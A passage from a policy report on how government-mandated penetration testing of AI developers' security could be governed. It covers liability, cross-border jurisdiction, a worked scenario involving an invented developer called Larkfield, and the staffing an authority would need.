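EU rules require financial firms' testers to have insurance that covers negligence and misconduct. Testers must be able to shut off their tools if an attack runs past its end date or outside its scope. After the test, they must remove any malware, delete the passwords they obtained and tell the firm which accounts they compromised. The rules also forbid them to destroy equipment without permission or to deliberately interrupt critical functions.

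Even a careful tester could cause a loss larger than its insurance. If a test attack stopped a training cluster of 100,000 chips for three days, the lost computing time would cost $14.4 million at $2 per chip per hour, not counting any delay to the model.

The developer could not easily recover the rest from a government that had ordered the test. The US Federal Tort Claims Act allows claims for negligence by federal employees but not contractors, and it excludes claims over decisions that involve policy judgement. Britain's financial regulators are immune from most claims for damages unless they act in bad faith.

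It is fair for the developer to bear most of this risk if it can pause the attack whenever it sees danger, as a bank can. It is less fair if the authority has chosen the tester or overruled a request to pause. In those cases, a testing law should make the authority pay for any losses the insurance does not cover.

Outsiders can suffer losses too. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a victim sue over unauthorised access if the losses, including the cost of investigating and responding, reach $5,000 in a year. If testers strayed into a cloud company's own systems, a few days of its engineers' time could exceed that amount.

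### Tests that cross borders

A government can regulate a foreign company that sells in its market, but it normally cannot enforce its laws on another country's territory without permission. The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers models in the EU, wherever the company is based, so the AI Office can request documents from a developer in California and the Commission can fine it. But EU officials cannot enter the developer's Californian offices without American consent.

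British courts also assume that a statute does not govern what foreign companies do abroad unless Parliament makes that clear. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court held that the Serious Fraud Office could not make KBR, an American engineering company that did no business in Britain, hand over documents it held abroad. A British testing law would need to expressly cover weights and staff in other countries. If the developer refused, the authority would still have to rely on fines and restricting sales in Britain.

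Britain has more leverage over equipment on its own soil. Martin (2026) reported in *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* that ministers wanted the power to order companies in critical sectors, including data centres, to disable or remove a supplier's equipment. Such an order could affect a data centre that an American developer rents, but the power would not authorise security testing.

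A tester in London who breaks into a server in Virginia is subject to both US criminal law and the Computer Misuse Act, which covers acts done in Britain against computers elsewhere. The US exemption would not protect a tester who worked for the NCSC, because it covers only American agencies.

EU financial authorities have a workable procedure for sharing responsibility for a test. When a bank operates in several member states, the authority in its home country normally leads. It decides which of the other countries' authorities to involve, and they have 20 working days to ask to observe or to assign their own test manager. The lead authority makes the decisions and can limit how many authorities take part. Observers receive the scope, the summary of findings, the repair plan and the attestation. Companies in the same group that share systems can take a joint test with one lead authority.

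The lead authority gives the bank one attestation, which other EU authorities can recognise instead of ordering their own tests. The rules do not bind countries outside the EU. The Bank of England can run a CBEST with foreign regulators only if they agree. Regulators that use different frameworks must settle the process and their responsibilities before the first meeting with the firm.

A similar arrangement for AI could ease the White House's concern about foreign officials examining American models. An American authority could lead the test, send Britain an attestation and confirm the repairs, without explaining how the testers got in. Britain might reasonably want to know more about any data centre on its territory.

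The two countries would also need permission to exchange findings. Telecompaper reported that the British government proposed in October to limit international information sharing under the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. The limit would not prevent an Anglo-American test, because the United States belongs to the Five Eyes, but it could stop Britain from sharing findings under the Bill with a Gulf state that hosted a developer's computing cluster.

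### A test of an invented developer

Larkfield, an invented company, has its headquarters in California. It trains its models in a leased data centre in Virginia and runs them for European customers from another near London. Both data centres hold copies of the models' weights.

Suppose also that Congress has passed a testing law and chosen a regulator to enforce it, and that Britain has made matching regulations that put Ofcom in charge of the London site. Neither law exists today. The American regulator leads the test. The NSA supplies intelligence with help from the NCSC, accredited private testers carry out the attack, and CAISI advises on the parts of Larkfield that only an AI specialist would understand.

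| Task | Who acts | Legal instrument | Document that changes hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select and compel | The regulator, joined by Ofcom | The US testing law and the UK regulations | Sealed test order |
| Approve scope | The regulator, advised by CAISI | A duty on suppliers that hold weights, and written consents | Scope document listing the owner of each system |
| Supply or check threat intelligence | The NSA and NCSC; the test manager approves | A new duty on the agencies to share | Tearline, then the threat intelligence report |
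| Set tester standards | The regulator | Accreditation rules under the testing law | Contract, proof of insurance and letter of authority |
| Oversee in secret | Test managers from the regulator and Ofcom | A secrecy clause and protection from both hacking laws | Attack plan and weekly progress reports |
| Receive full results | The regulator; CAISI sees the parts on AI | A duty to report, with protection from disclosure | Reports by the testers and the defenders |
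| Compel repair | The regulator, and Ofcom for London | Power to order a repair because of a finding | Repair plan, and an order if necessary |
| Certify and share lessons | The regulator; Ofcom recognises the result | A recognition clause in each law | Attestation and anonymised lessons |

**Select and compel.** The regulator sends the order to Larkfield's chief executive. The most likely failure is that Larkfield goes to court to dispute whether the law covers it. That could reveal the test before it starts, as an appeal against an Ofcom notice could. The regulator could publish a yearly list of the companies it may test, without dates, so that any disputes over inclusion happen long before an order arrives.

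**Approve scope.** CAISI lists the assets that testers should try to reach. They include the finished weights, Larkfield's unreleased models and the tools it uses to adjust a model's behaviour, where an intruder could plant a backdoor. CAISI also lists checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. A test manager from a bank regulator might list the finished model but overlook a checkpoint from the previous week that is almost as good.

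The scope will probably fail where it includes systems Larkfield doesn't control. The company that runs the London data centre may refuse to let testers attack the network it uses to manage doors, power and remote access. The American regulator can't overrule that refusal, but Ofcom can if the British regulations cover such operators.

**Supply or check threat intelligence.** The NSA's tearline describes how a foreign service has targeted data centre administrators. A commercial provider combines this with its own research on Larkfield and proposes several attack scenarios. Under the EU rules for banks, the control team would choose at least three, and no more than one could be based on an imagined future threat. Including one could be useful here, because AI is changing how attackers work.

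The NSA may remove so much from the tearline that the testers learn nothing new. A cleared test manager should compare the tearline with the original and be able to ask for more. The voluntary partnerships under NSPM-11 would not give the manager that right.

**Setting tester standards.** Larkfield chooses testers from the regulator's register, and they receive a letter naming the sites, the dates and someone the police can call. The main danger is a shortage of independent firms, since the best ones may already work on Larkfield's defences. A testing law could copy the EU's exception for banks and allow a team with slightly less experience than the rules require, but it should not allow a firm to test defences it helped build.

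The testers get into the Virginia site with a contractor's password, while a colleague tries to talk her way into the London building. The test managers oversee this stage in secret. This is when the defenders or guards are most likely to mistake the test for a real attack and call the authorities, so the managers should already have told one named official at the FBI and one at Britain's National Crime Agency about it.

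The opposite mistake, assuming that every alarm came from the testers, would be worse because the control team could ignore a real spy. The team should check each alarm against the testers' records before it tells anyone to stand down.

**Receive full results.** The testers report that they reached the weights in Virginia through an account that the data centre's operator uses for maintenance. Larkfield's lawyers, worried about lawsuits, may cut so much from the report that the regulator cannot judge how serious the weakness is. A test manager could read the full report at Larkfield's office without taking a copy. Ofcom would receive the findings on London and a summary of the rest.

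**Compel repair.** Larkfield writes a repair plan but cannot carry it out, because the maintenance account belongs to the operator. Weaknesses of this kind are likely to stay open longest. The regulator needs the power to give orders to the operator as well as to Larkfield, or to make Larkfield move its weights elsewhere until the operator has fixed the account.

**Certify and share lessons.** The regulator confirms that the test followed the rules and privately warns other developers about maintenance accounts. British ministers might still demand their own test if they felt they had seen too little of this one. Involving an Ofcom test manager from the beginning makes that less likely.

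Dividing the work this way lets each body do what it is good at, but it also creates more points where the test can stall. In Larkfield's case, at least seven organisations have to keep the test secret: the regulator, Ofcom, the NSA, the NCSC, CAISI, the testing firm and the intelligence provider. The lead regulator should therefore have the final say on everything except matters reserved to the British authorities, and each of the others should tell only the people who need to know.

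### How many people the authority needs

Testing six developers every three years means running two tests a year. With two test managers on each test, this would take four managers, assuming that a test lasts about a year and no manager works on two at once.

Longer tests would raise the number slightly. If each lasted 60 weeks, an average of about 2.3 would be under way at any time, and the authority would need five managers. If it had to test 15 developers, the upper end of what the EU's experts expected, it would run five tests a year and need 10 to 12 managers and a few support staff.

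This is too little work to justify a separate agency. A new agency would need its own director, lawyers, secure offices and clearances, and these could easily cost more than the test managers. If two of its four managers left for better-paid jobs, half of its testing could stop. A team inside an existing body could share those costs and borrow staff when it was short.

The small number of tests would also make it hard for managers to gain experience. Each would see only about one a year, whereas the Bank of England's latest published lessons draw on 13. The authority could send new managers to work on bank tests first, or borrow experienced managers from a financial regulator.

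The best argument for a separate agency is independence, since a department that promotes AI companies or buys their products could press the team to test them less rigorously. Congress or Parliament could reduce this risk by giving the team a protected budget and letting its head issue test orders without a minister's approval. A new agency would make more sense if it also audited developers, investigated incidents and enforced security standards. It would then have enough work for a permanent staff, and threat-led testing would be a small part of its job.
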